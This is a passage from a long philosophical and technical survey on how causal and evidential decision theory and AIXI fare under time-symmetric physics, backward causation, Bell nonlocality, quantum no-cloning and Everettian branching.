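A second model reverses the first arrow, so that the umbrella affects the pressure. The product $P(\text{umbrella})\,P(\text{pressure}\mid\text{umbrella})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{pressure})$ gives every combination the same probability as before, so the two models fit any record of her ordinary days equally well. In the second model, however, leaving the umbrella lowers the chance of rain to 30 percent. CDT then assigns leaving it a value of 7 instead of 4, compared with 5 for taking it, and so recommends leaving it. The obvious reason to reject the second model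 is that the pressure falls before she reaches for the umbrella.

In AIXI, no percept can depend on a later action, because each environment program has to return the percept for one cycle before it reads the action for the next. This constraint doesn't require a causal graph.

### Laws that work in both directions

The order of cause and effect does not come from the basic laws of motion. *Causality in Physics* (2026) describes these laws as symmetric in time to an excellent approximation, so a film of colliding molecules played in reverse would also show motion consistent with them.

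Statistical reasoning alone does not distinguish the past from the future. Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* gives the example of an ice cube in an isolated pail of warm water. Almost all arrangements of molecules that look like this lead to melted ice later. But almost all of them also came from melted ice, so the same reasoning implies that the cube formed spontaneously out of lukewarm water. The usual remedy is the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This excludes nearly all the histories in which ice cubes form spontaneously.

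Nobody has rigorously derived the order of cause and effect from the Past Hypothesis and realistic laws. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) derives it in a toy model.

### A reversible world with one-way causes

The model extends the baker's map, named after the kneading of dough. As Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, defines it, the map stretches a square to $m$ times its width, squeezes it to $1/m$ of its height, then cuts it and stacks the pieces back into a square. Written in base $m$, this just moves the digits of a point's position along by one place. The causal version has four parts:

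1. Each system has a visible state, such as a whole number, and a hidden row of digits that is endless in both directions. Each digit takes one of $m$ values.
2. At each event, one system's row moves one place to the left. A reversible rule then converts the visible state and the digit now in the key position into a new state and digit. The visible states of other systems may affect which rule applies.
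3. At time 0, the digits are independent of one another and of the visible states, and all their values are equally likely. The visible states can start in any way.
4. An observer sees the visible states and ignores the digits. This step is the coarse-graining.

Every event uses a digit that has not affected anything before, so the digit works like a fresh roll of an $m$-sided die. The visible states therefore satisfy the causal Markov condition exactly, with arrows from earlier states to later ones, even though the full rules are deterministic and reversible.

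In Ebtekar and Hutter's main example, one system is a counter and the other is a memory. Both start at 0, and $m$ is 3. The counter moves by $r-1$ when its digit is $r$, so it goes down by one, stays or goes up by one with equal probability. Between its two moves, the memory combines its own contents with the counter's value by binary addition without carrying. Since the memory holds 0, this leaves a copy. If the two digits are 2 and 0, the history is:

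| Time | Event | Counter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | the counter moves by +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | the memory copies the counter | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | the counter moves by −1 | 0 | 1 |

Running the rules backward from time 3 restores the initial state. Along the way, the counter moves to exactly the value in the memory, even though the two systems are not interacting. The memory goes blank, and the counter returns to 0. Ebtekar and Hutter call such convergences "miracles". They happen because the digits at time 3 are correlated with the visible states.

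If someone gave the digits fresh random values at time 3 and then ran the rules backward, the counter would reach the recorded value only one time in three. From there it would return to 0 one time in three, so one run in nine would retrace the original history. The visible states would behave as if time 3 were the beginning, so the causal order points away from whichever moment has the independent digits. The digits don't have to be perfectly independent, since Ebtekar's 2021 paper shows that any continuous starting distribution eventually leads to nearly the same behavior.

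The model also explains why an intervention doesn't change the past. Changing the rule for one event changes the probabilities of its results and of whatever follows, but not those of earlier events. The backward description doesn't allow such a local change, because the probabilities at each step depend on the other rules and the starting state. Strictly, nobody can intervene on the whole model universe, because its rules are fixed. Ebtekar and Hutter use $do$ for influences that reach one part of it from outside.

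### What the model proves

Ebtekar and Hutter prove that the entropy of an isolated system's visible state, meaning the uncertainty about that state, never falls. The counter's entropy is 0 bits at the start, 1.58 bits after one move and 2.20 bits after two. The theorem relies on reversible microscopic rules, which prevent many visible states from leading to only a few.

A second theorem covers systems under outside influence. The entropy of such a system can fall, but the uncertainty that remains about it once the state of whatever influences it is known cannot. For example, at time 2 the memory holds the counter's exact value, so a device could use the memory to set the counter back to 0. This would lower the counter's entropy by 1.58 bits, but the uncertainty about the counter given the memory was already zero.

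Their other main result is that a record of the future is impossible. A record is a system whose visible state depends on the state of another system at a different time, whatever rules govern that other system. The memory is a record of the counter's value at time 1, because it would have copied that value correctly however the counter had reached it. But for any supposed record of the future, some choice of rules for the intervening period would make it wrong. At time 2, for example, the memory gives only a one-in-three chance of correctly guessing where the counter will be at time 3. A weather forecast is not a record in this sense, since it works only if the forecaster knows how the weather develops.

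Most accounts derive the other differences between past and future from rising entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter start instead from the causal order, because the second law by itself would allow two systems that never interact to become correlated, as long as their separate entropies rose enough. The causal Markov condition rules this out. Some experiments in quantum physics challenge that condition, but the toy model contains no quantum effects.

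Ebtekar and Hutter's remarks on evolution, agents and decision theory are informal, and the paper doesn't prove which decision theory would evolve. If the microscopic rules stay the same, so do the forward probabilities, and a population can adapt to them. The backward probabilities generally change. Competing organisms that respond differently to the same situation are a physical counterpart of an agent's alternative acts, so selection may favor agents that imagine each response, estimate its results and choose the best, which resembles CDT. They add that when agents must predict one another, choosing as if one could affect the past may sometimes work better, as functional decision theory suggests.

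Real matter has no dedicated source of fresh randomness. Chaos or quantum effects might provide it, but Ebtekar and Hutter's earlier paper on thermodynamics lists as an open problem the question of when a coarse description of a real system is even approximately Markovian. That paper also explains why a low-entropy beginning is not enough for entropy to keep rising. If a system starts in a typical low-entropy state, one can show that its entropy will not fall below the starting value. But the states that follow are no longer typical, so the argument cannot be repeated to show a continued rise. The initial state must also keep supplying what looks like fresh randomness.

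### Worlds without a special beginning

A world might have no low-entropy beginning, or its entropy might fall. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (Williams 2022) describes a kitchen in which scrambled eggs unscramble and jump back into their shells. This requires exact coordination among vast numbers of particles. Displacing a few makes entropy start rising again, and the eggs stay scrambled.

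Philosophers disagree about what causes what in a world where entropy falls. Huw Price holds that creatures living there would experience time in the opposite direction from us, and that causes would run in that direction for them. Matt Farr holds that reversing time leaves the causal order unchanged, since only the original order fits the causal Markov condition. Williams argues that such a world has no causal relations, or at least that we have no right to apply our causal concepts to it. Nearly any intervention there would destroy the whole pattern of events, so one couldn't change a cause and watch one particular effect change with it.

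On Price's view, CDT could recommend actions as usual, with past and future exchanged. On Williams's view, CDT may have no causal structure to use and so be unable to recommend anything. *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) describes a mixed case, a universe with similar conditions at both ends, where the arrow of time points forward near one end and backward near the other. Agents near each end could use CDT locally, but those at opposite ends would disagree about which events could still be influenced.

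*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) considers regions where no special condition holds at either end. Experimenters normally control how an experiment starts but not how it finishes. In such a region, any remaining control would be symmetric in time. This leaves a weak kind of influence, identified by comparing cases with different conditions at a boundary. These comparisons use ordinary conditional probabilities, so they suit evidential decision theory (EDT) better than causal decision theory (CDT).

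### Acts that change the microscopic past

Even our own world may allow acts to make a slight difference to the past. Lewis tried to rule this out without assuming that time has a direction. On his account, one small miracle is enough for history to diverge from ours, but it would take many to erase every trace of the different act and return to our history. Loewer reports an objection from David Albert and Elga. Entropy falls when our history is run backward, but nudging a few particles along the way would soon make it rise instead. Viewed forward, the resulting world has a very different past in which the other act occurs, then one small miracle, then a future that perfectly matches ours. Lewis's criteria count this world as at least as close to ours as one with the same past and a different future.

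Loewer replaces closeness with probability. Begin with a uniform distribution over all the microscopic states compatible with the Past Hypothesis, and let the laws carry it forward. Let $M$ be the present macrostate, the state of the world at the scale of things like temperature and density. Then "if I decided $D$, the probability of $B$ would be $x$" is true when

$$P(B\mid M\wedge D)=x .$$

The macrostate $M$ does not determine an agent's decision, because a decision is too small a brain event. $M$ does include records of the past, such as footprints and photographs, so conditioning on a different decision hardly changes the probabilities of large past events, but it can greatly change the probabilities of large future events, which have left no records yet. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* reaches a similar conclusion about interventions and adds that the asymmetry appears only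 at the macroscopic scale.

If you had decided differently, the same physical laws would still have held, but some particles would certainly have been in different places long ago. Loewer denies that this gives anyone control over the past, because control requires knowing which past facts correspond to which decision.

Although Loewer's rule is a conditional probability, it can support CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the macrostate already determines whether the closed box contains a million. An agent that holds fixed its probabilities for the possible macrostates and applies Loewer's rule within each will take both boxes. The same agent wins Suzie's bet on what the past has determined, because the proposition being bet on depends on microscopic facts that vary with the agent's act.

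Albert's version of the account has the stranger consequence that keeping your fingers still can count as a cause of Atlantis. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no trace, and you have just kept your fingers still. If you had snapped them, the world would still contain no trace of Atlantis, so Atlantis would probably not have existed. Albert's answer, as Stradis (2022) explains in *Backward Causation*, is that nobody could detect such a case, because without records nobody has reason to believe in Atlantis.

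Stradis objects that the past is full of small unrecorded events, such as a carp splashing in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty, and that present acts would cause all of them. To solve this, Stradis argues that such events are in fact recorded, but that the records disperse into traces too scattered to recognize. For deciding how to act, though, Loewer's simpler reply is enough. The probability that Atlantis existed is equally low whether or not you snap your fingers, so it gives no reason to prefer either act.

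### News from the future

An agent with knowledge of the future poses a harder test for CDT. In an example from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, two presents are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one present, but the sticker doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle who perceives the future tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy.

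Let the toy be worth 100 and the coal 0. An EDT agent who trusts the oracle completely values putting the sticker on their own present at 100 and on their sister's at 0. A CDT agent reasons that Santa has already packed the presents. If the toy is in the agent's own present with probability $x$, both acts are worth $100x$, so the agent is indifferent.

The causal graph for this case may contain a loop. Your choice helps determine which present has both the sticker and the toy, that outcome causes the oracle's report, and the report may influence your choice. Pearl's product formula does not cover loops. Gallow solves this by imagining that your choice does not depend on its own causes, which removes the arrow from the report to the choice and breaks the loop. On this approach, if you had put the sticker on the other present, the contents would have been the same and the oracle's report might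 have been false. Gallow concludes that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT and only raises the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem in another form.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, draws the opposite lesson. Lewis accepted that reliable news from a crystal ball should override what you know about a coin's chances. Price finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's CDT and proposes tying causation to the agent's evidence, as Lewis tied chance to rational belief. In the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, taking one box then counts as a cause of the million, and CDT and EDT agree. In more realistic versions, Price agrees with causalists that the agent should take both boxes, and argues that EDT should recommend this too. Price and Gallow disagree about whether causal facts can differ from what an agent's act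 is evidence for, which cannot be determined from the formulas.

If an act affects the past, causal decision theory (CDT) can take that effect into account. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, note that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem sees the future choice, the contents of the box depend on that choice, so the agent can cause the million to be there by taking one box. The disputed cases are those where it is unclear what depends on what.

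In one such case, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne take from Nikk Effingham, you travel to a past archaeological dig where finders keep what they unearth. Tomorrow's newspaper, brought back from the future, reports that a one-thumbed person will find a statue you want. Everyone there has two thumbs, and you have hedge clippers. Suppose you value the statue at 100 and losing a thumb at −40, and the newspaper is 90 percent likely to be right whatever you do. Under EDT, cutting off your thumb has a value of at least 50, and keeping it has a value of at most 10.

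Effingham argues that CDT agrees, starting from a bet that a time traveller will kill his own grandfather before the grandfather has any children. You should refuse the bet at any odds, however good the traveller's aim, because he cannot succeed. The "what if" statements relevant to choice must therefore hold fixed whatever makes success impossible. Bourne and Caddick Bourne accept that this may show that, given the report, you won't find the statue if you keep both thumbs. But for finding the statue to depend causally on losing the thumb, it must also be true that you would find it if you cut the thumb off, and the grandfather bet does not establish that.

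AIXI can account for the newspaper with a program that prints a report at random and later gives the statue to whoever fits the report. This program keeps the required order and predicts the same percepts that a real message from the future would produce. But no program in the class can be guaranteed to report AIXI's own next action correctly, because it must print the report before it reads the action and must allow for every action AIXI could take.

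The bilking argument would apply to a real world with such reports, because someone who learns of an effect before producing its supposed cause can refrain from producing it. *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* points out that backward influence escapes this argument if nobody can observe the effect in time, and suggests that a deliberating agent hold fixed only the part of the past it has access to. Such influence would be hard to detect directly. The computers that use time loops to solve the halting problem avoid contradiction because the loop must settle into a consistent distribution.

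### Where EDT depends on temporal order

EDT's formula treats earlier and later outcomes the same way. It needs no causal arrows, so it gives each act a value in all of these cases, provided the agent has the relevant probabilities and assigns each act a probability above zero.

The walker learns those probabilities from memory. She remembers past days, so she knows that it rains on 90 percent of the days when she takes her umbrella. But a memory is informative only if its earlier condition was known. Suppose a one-bit memory records another bit by adding it to its own value without carrying, so that 1 plus 1 gives 0. If the memory starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, its final value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bit was, so reading it reveals nothing about that bit. Loewer, following Albert, regards the Past Hypothesis as the assumption about earlier conditions that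 makes the world's records trustworthy.

Without that assumption, an agent's apparent memories may be random fluctuations, like those of a Boltzmann brain. The agent can't rule this out by appealing to the second law, because it learned that law from records too. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) argues that the usual argument for being a Boltzmann brain contradicts itself. Even so, an agent that starts with equal probability for every microscopic state can't learn from experience, because it will always find a fluctuation the more likely explanation. Ebtekar and Hutter mention that one could fix this by taking some physics as given from the start or by using a prior that favors simple worlds, as Solomonoff's does.

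The timing of evidence also matters in EDT, as it did for the agent that looked into Newcomb's closed box before choosing. EDT relies on there being no records of the future. If an agent had a perfectly reliable record of what it was about to do, only one act would have positive probability, and EDT would have nothing to compare it with.

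## Definite facts and copyable information

The toy memory that recorded a counter's value worked because the counter had a definite value and copying it changed nothing. The standard theories of agency assume the same about the world in general. Each of Savage's states specifies every relevant fact at once, and AIXI can reread its record of the past any number of times. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, point out that AIXI plans by copying this record into working memory to explore possible futures. Quantum mechanics limits both definite values and copying.

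### Superposition, measurement and entanglement

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1, when someone measures it. Its state has the form

$$\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle,\qquad |\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1.$$

The state $|0\rangle$ always gives the result 0, and $|1\rangle$ always gives 1. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are amplitudes, which may be negative or complex. According to the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, $|\alpha|^2$ for 0 and $|\beta|^2$ for 1. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so measuring it again gives no more information about $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

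If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition, which is different from being in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ without our knowing which. An experimenter can also measure at an angle $\theta$, which gives 0 with certainty for the state $\cos\theta\,|0\rangle+\sin\theta\,|1\rangle$. At 45 degrees, a qubit with two equal positive amplitudes therefore always gives 0, while a qubit that was already in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ would give 0 only half the time.

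Two qubits are entangled if they have a joint state but neither has a definite state of its own. An example is

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\big).$$

Each qubit on its own behaves like a fair coin. If the experimenters measure the two qubits at angles that differ by $\delta$, the results agree with probability $\cos^2\delta$, so they always agree when the angles are equal. Matching instructions from the qubits' common source could explain the perfect agreement at equal angles, but the physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that they cannot account for all the results that quantum mechanics predicts.

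### A game with a limit of 75 percent

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, demonstrates Bell's point with simple counting. A referee sends Alice and Bob one random bit each, and each replies with a bit without communicating with the other. If both received a 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.

Suppose they agree on a plan in which Alice answers $a_0$ or $a_1$, depending on her question, and Bob answers $b_0$ or $b_1$. To win every round they need

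$$a_0=b_0,\quad a_0=b_1,\quad a_1=b_0,\quad a_1\neq b_1.$$

The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the inequality. Every plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of questions, and the players win at most 75 percent of the time. Always answering 0 reaches this limit. Shared random numbers don't help, because they only let the players switch between plans that have the same limit.

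With an entangled pair, they can do better by letting each question determine an angle of measurement. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, give these angles:

| Questions | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Difference | Answers needed | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | same | 85.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | same | 85.4% |
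| 1 and 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | same | 85.4% |
| 1 and 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | different | 85.4% |

No quantum strategy wins with probability above $\cos^2(\pi/8)$. The quantum advantage survives some noise. According to *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement* (2026), players whose entanglement survives with probability $p$ can still win with probability at least $p\cos^2(\pi/8)+(1-p)/2$, which is above 75 percent when $p$ exceeds about 0.71.

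Experiments have repeatedly exceeded the classical limit. They rule out any account in which the particles carry answers prepared independently of the questions and no influence passes between the two sides. An influence that travels faster than light, or a hidden link between the particles and the choice of questions, could still explain the results. The results don't allow faster-than-light messages, because Alice's answer is 0 half the time whatever question Bob receives.

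A second game from Cleve and colleagues tests the assumption that all questions have definite answers at the same time. No three-by-three grid of zeros and ones can have an even sum in every row and an odd sum in every column, because the total would be even when added by rows and odd when added by columns. In the game, Alice must fill in one row or column correctly, and Bob must give the same value as Alice for one of its squares. Without entanglement, they win at most 17 times in 18. With two entangled pairs, they always win, even though there is no complete grid from which they could read their answers.

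Savage's table can be consistent with these results if its states describe whole experiments. A state may specify what would happen if Alice filled in the top row and if she filled in the left column, as long as the corner square is allowed to differ between the two. It may also let her answer depend on Bob's question. But it can't give each question one answer that holds whatever else anyone asks.

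### Causal graphs that need exact tuning

Bell's assumptions correspond to a causal graph in which Alice's and Bob's answers share a common cause, and each answer also depends on the question that person is asked. *Relating Wigner's Friend Scenarios to Nonclassical Causal Compatibility* (2023) explains that this graph follows either from a ban on faster-than-light influence or from a ban on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means that two variables are independent only because the model's parameters have exactly the right values.

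The graph cannot produce a success rate of 85 percent. An added arrow from Alice's question to Bob's answer could account for it, but *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) shows why this requires fine-tuning. Suppose the arrow carries a bit to Bob's side that equals Alice's question if a hidden bit is 0 and its opposite if the hidden bit is 1. If the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the bit that arrives reveals nothing about her question. If the hidden bit were 0 in 51 percent of rounds, Bob's results could depend slightly on her question, and over many rounds she could send him a message faster than light.

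Wood and Spekkens prove that every classical causal model of these correlations has this problem, including models in which a common cause influences both the questions and the answers, and models in which later choices influence earlier states without forming a causal loop. They also show that standard algorithms for discovering causes don't detect the problem, because they use only information about which variables are independent. The CHSH experiment has the same independences as an ordinary experiment that Bell's graph explains.

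One option is to accept the fine-tuning. *A sideways look at faithfulness for quantum correlations* (2020) questions the ban on fine-tuning by comparing the entangled pair with a single photon that passes through two polarizing filters in turn. The same analysis applies to the photon, so anyone who insists on the ban must also give up a causal explanation in that case. Another option is to change the definition of a causal model. *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) reports that the usual response is to give up the causal Markov condition, and describes a research programme that modifies the classical framework to fit quantum correlations. CDT would then need a matching definition of intervention.

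### A bet against quantum mechanics

All these causal accounts can predict the same results, but CDT's advice may depend on which of them the agent believes. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, uses this to build a version of Newcomb's problem that a laboratory could run. Alice has a long row of boxes in Amsterdam, and Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Each presses a red or a green button on every box and gets +1 or −1. The game depends on the quantity

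$$F=\langle a_rb_r\rangle+\langle a_rb_g\rangle+\langle a_gb_r\rangle-\langle a_gb_g\rangle,$$

where $\langle a_rb_g\rangle$ is the average product of their results when Alice presses red and Charlie presses green. Alice may take $1,000, or play and win $1,000,000 if $F$ exceeds 2.8. If all four combinations of buttons are equally common, $F=2$ corresponds to winning 75 percent of CHSH rounds, and $F=2\sqrt2$, about 2.83, corresponds to 85 percent. The boxes contain entangled particles, and Alice knows that almost everyone who plays wins.

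EDT tells her to play. Under CDT, she averages over dependency hypotheses $K$ without letting her act change their probabilities. Cavalcanti adds that Charlie's results lie outside her influence, so each hypothesis must treat the two sides separately:

$$P(a,b\mid A,B)=\sum_K P(K)\,P(a\mid A,K)\,P(b\mid B,K).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the buttons, and $a$ and $b$ are the results. This formula is for answers prepared in advance, and it never gives an $F$ above 2. Alice therefore takes the $1,000, no matter how many winners she has seen.

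Her decision depends on what she thinks explains the correlations:

| Causal account | Highest $F$ she expects under CDT, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| The correlations have no cause | 2 |
| An influence travels between the sides faster than light | 2.83 |
| A common cause fixes the button presses and the results (superdeterminism) | 2 |
| The choice of button influences the particles' earlier state | 2.83 |

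Cavalcanti argues that a reasonable agent gives at least some probability $\varepsilon$ to the accounts with a limit of 2. The expected value of $F$ is then at most $2\varepsilon+2\sqrt2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is always below the true value. Someone could therefore set the threshold for the prize between these two values and make Alice refuse a bet she would win.

That last step doesn't work for a prize with a threshold. A single causal account applies to all the boxes, so if $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, Alice expects a 95 percent chance of the million and should play. The argument does work if the prize is proportional to $F$. A ticket that pays $1,000 times $F$ would pay about $2,828. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, Alice values it at no more than $2,787, so she refuses to buy it for $2,800.

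A causalist can also dispute the table's entry for correlations without a cause. Cavalcanti keeps the two sides separate, arguing that Alice could otherwise influence Charlie's result by influencing her own. But Alice chooses only a button, and each of Charlie's results has a probability of one half whichever button she presses. She could therefore treat the shared quantum state as her dependency hypothesis and use the joint probabilities it implies. Lewis's formula allows this, and she would then expect 2.83 and play.

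That leaves superdeterminism, which Cavalcanti says has very low credibility in general. A causalist who believes in it can say, as in Newcomb's problem, that the prize goes to people whose choices happen to match a state of affairs they didn't cause. Self-knowledge would not remove this conflict with EDT, because an agent that could learn the hidden variables could also send messages faster than light.

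### What classical AIXI can predict

Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, rebuilds AIXI for a quantum world. The environment programs run on a quantum Turing machine, and the agent can act by measuring part of its environment or by changing it without measuring it. The universal mixture becomes

$$\Xi_Q(a_{1:m})=\sum_{Q}2^{-K_Q(Q)}\,\rho^{Q}(a_{1:m}),$$

where $Q$ is a quantum environment and $K_Q(Q)$ is the length of its shortest program. The matrix $\rho^Q$ describes the state that $Q$ prepares after the actions $a_{1:m}$, and it determines the probability of every measurement result. If no measurement disturbs any other, the mixture reduces to the ordinary universal prior.

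Perrier sketches a proof that the expected error at step $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, but describes convergence as an open question. The sketch derives this rate by dividing a fixed bound by $t$. As in Solomonoff's theorem, this would limit only the average error per step.

Perrier also claims that classical AIXI assigns zero probability to correlations that break Bell's limit, and so could never predict them. This is wrong, because AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable probability law and doesn't require environments to be local. In Perrier's example, a single agent chooses the measurements on both sides and sees both results. A short classical program gives the right probabilities:

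1. Read both questions.
2. Choose Alice's answer with a fair coin.
3. Give Bob the winning answer with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, and the losing answer otherwise.

By Bell's theorem, two separated devices can't reproduce the quantum correlations if each receives only one of the two questions. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI's environment, which is a single program that reads the agent's whole action. If that program is 200 bits long, Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared prediction error to about 69 over any number of rounds. Wood and Spekkens mention Ben Toner and Dave Bacon's more general model, which uses classical communication to reproduce the correlations for any choice of measurements.

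The same reasoning covers the three-by-three grid, because a program can make a square's value depend on which row or column Alice fills in. More generally, a classical computer can simulate a quantum one given enough time, and AIXI's definition puts no limit on time. Any computable quantum environment that returns ordinary percepts is therefore in AIXI's class. The simulator adds only a fixed number of bits to the program.

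An agent that can predict the correlations may still lack the equipment to use them. If the environment supplies entangled pairs and lets AIXI set the measurement angles, AIXI can learn settings that win 85 percent of CHSH rounds. Without entanglement, two halves of an agent that cannot communicate will win at most 75 percent, even if both know quantum mechanics perfectly. AIXI's formula doesn't describe such an agent, because it assumes a single policy that takes the whole history as input.

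Quantum hardware would matter more to an agent with limited time. Perrier's example is boson sampling, in which photons pass through an optical network and detectors record where they come out. A quantum device can produce these samples quickly, but computer scientists have strong theoretical reasons to believe that no classical computer can do so efficiently. A classical agent that had to predict the results by a deadline would probably fail. Perrier expects a classical agent to nearly match the quantum agent in a reasonable time if the environment has little entanglement.

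### Copying and choosing without classical records

Perrier's agent still receives its percepts as classical records, which it can copy freely. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue that no agent could do without such records. They define an agent as something that can model its world, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They then consider a system without decoherence, the process by which a system's contact with its surroundings drives it towards one stable set of states, such as definite positions.

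Their argument begins with the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine correctly copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ onto a blank qubit. Quantum evolution is linear, so what happens to a superposition is the superposition of what happens to its parts. The machine must therefore turn $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$ into

$$\alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle.$$

Two true copies would instead have the state

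$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle.$$

These are equal only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. If both amplitudes are $1/\sqrt2$, the failed copy is the entangled pair from the CHSH game.

An agent that cannot exactly copy an unknown quantum state has trouble modeling its world. It can move the state into its memory, but this removes the state from the environment, so the model doesn't help the agent act there. Comparing actions is also hard because the agent needs a fresh copy of its model for each one. Approximate copying gives two copies that each have a 5/6 chance of passing a test for the original state. The chance falls to 70 percent with ten copies and approaches two thirds as the number of copies grows. A random state passes half the time on average.

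Adlam and colleagues then allow the agent one perfect copy for each action, plus one to act on. Suppose it wants to turn a qubit into $|0\rangle$ and can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. It leaves the first copy alone and flips the second, and a circuit uses the two results to control what happens to the third. This works perfectly if the qubit starts in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$. But because the circuit is linear, its behaviour in those cases also determines what it does to superpositions, where it applies a mixture of actions. If the qubit starts with probabilities of 3/4 for 0 and 1/4 for 1, the circuit succeeds only 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for leaving the qubit alone.

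That result depends on having one trial copy per action. With ten copies per action, a circuit could count how often each action led to 0 and apply the more successful one, without anyone measuring the count. In this example, leaving the qubit alone would succeed more often in the trials with probability 98.6 percent, so the circuit's success rate would be at least 74 percent. More copies would bring the rate arbitrarily close to 75 percent. Linearity rules out a perfect choice for every unknown state, but an agent can still choose reliably if it has many copies and its actions clearly differ in value. Adlam and colleagues leave open whether better circuits exist.

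The conclusion Adlam and colleagues reach also depends on what counts as an agent. A thermostat-like system that applies one fixed operation to every input needs no copies, so it can be purely quantum. They exclude such systems because they want to describe the kind of deliberation people do. They argue that a stored table of responses would be too large for a complex world, and that even a neural network in effect copies its data whenever one node feeds several others. But much of what a deliberating agent copies is its own knowledge, such as the rules by which the world changes. An agent built to prepare a known state can prepare it again without cloning anything.

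The difficulty comes from unknown states in the environment, and Adlam and colleagues accept that a classical agent can't clone those either. An agent can meet all three of their requirements if it knows that its environment contains only states from one known set, such as $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Decoherence provides such a set at the scale of people and computers, so the standard theories' assumption about copying is safe there.

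### Expected utility when every outcome happens

In Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation of quantum mechanics, the state always evolves linearly, and decoherence separates it into branches. Each possible result of a measurement occurs in some of the branches, and the agent has a successor in every branch. Adlam and colleagues exempt these agents from their argument because decoherence makes copying possible within a branch. But an agent about to measure a qubit knows that both results will occur, so it isn't clear what the probabilities in the expected utility formula mean.

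David Wallace developed a 1999 proposal by David Deutsch into a theorem. According to the theorem, a rational agent that knows the quantum state must weight each branch by its squared amplitude, as in the Born rule. Cavalcanti describes Deutsch and Wallace's programme as an attempt to reconstruct features of quantum mechanics from decision theory.

The argument starts with a qubit whose two amplitudes are equal. One bet pays a prize if the result is 0, and another pays the same prize if it is 1. Suppose the agent collects any prize and then erases every record of the result. Both bets then lead to the same physical state, in which a branch with the prize and a branch without it have equal amplitudes. If the agent cares only about the physical state, it must value the bets equally, so each result has a weight of one half.

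If the squared amplitudes are 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1, the agent can measure a second qubit whenever the result is 0, splitting that branch into two equal parts. All three branches now have equal amplitudes, and a bet on 0 pays in two of them, so the weight of 0 is 2/3. Similar splits cover all other fractions, and a continuity assumption extends the result to irrational numbers.

The proof needs several assumptions about the agent and the acts open to it:

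- The agent ranks all its options consistently, and its later selves agree with its plans.
- Only the physical state matters to it, not how that state came about.
- Branching has no value or cost in itself.
- Very small changes in the quantum state don't reverse a clear preference.
- Acts such as erasing a record are available.

Without the assumption about branching, the agent could count branches instead. It would give 0 a weight of 1/2 before the extra measurement and 2/3 after it. Wallace replies that branching happens constantly and that decoherence doesn't determine an exact number of branches, so nobody could follow such a rule.

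The main objection is that an agent might reasonably care about all its branches together. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof to exist in at least one branch and doesn't mind how many others lack it. An act that produces the proof in branches with a total weight of 1 percent is then as good as one that produces it everywhere. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference, and Wallace's consistency assumption excludes it by having each later self judge acts by what happens in its own branch. Evaluating outcomes separately makes sense when only one of them will be real, but in Everett's world they all are, so the mathematician can ask why the other branches shouldn't count.

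An Everettian could instead adopt a basic rule of weighting outcomes by their squared amplitudes, without deriving the rule from rationality. The expected utility formula would keep its form, but its probabilities would no longer have to represent uncertainty about which outcome will happen.

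## States independent of acts, and finite value

Savage's version of expected utility theory derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy seven postulates, the agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility. According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), exactly one set of probabilities then fits the preferences, together with a utility function that has an upper and a lower limit. The proof also needs assumptions about which states and acts exist, and a physical world may not satisfy them.

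### Eggs, exams and coins

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, infers probabilities from bets. In his example, someone is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and wins a dollar if she names one that turns out to be good. If she names the brown egg, Savage infers that she considers it more likely to be good than the white one. He assumes that she would name the same egg for any other prize.

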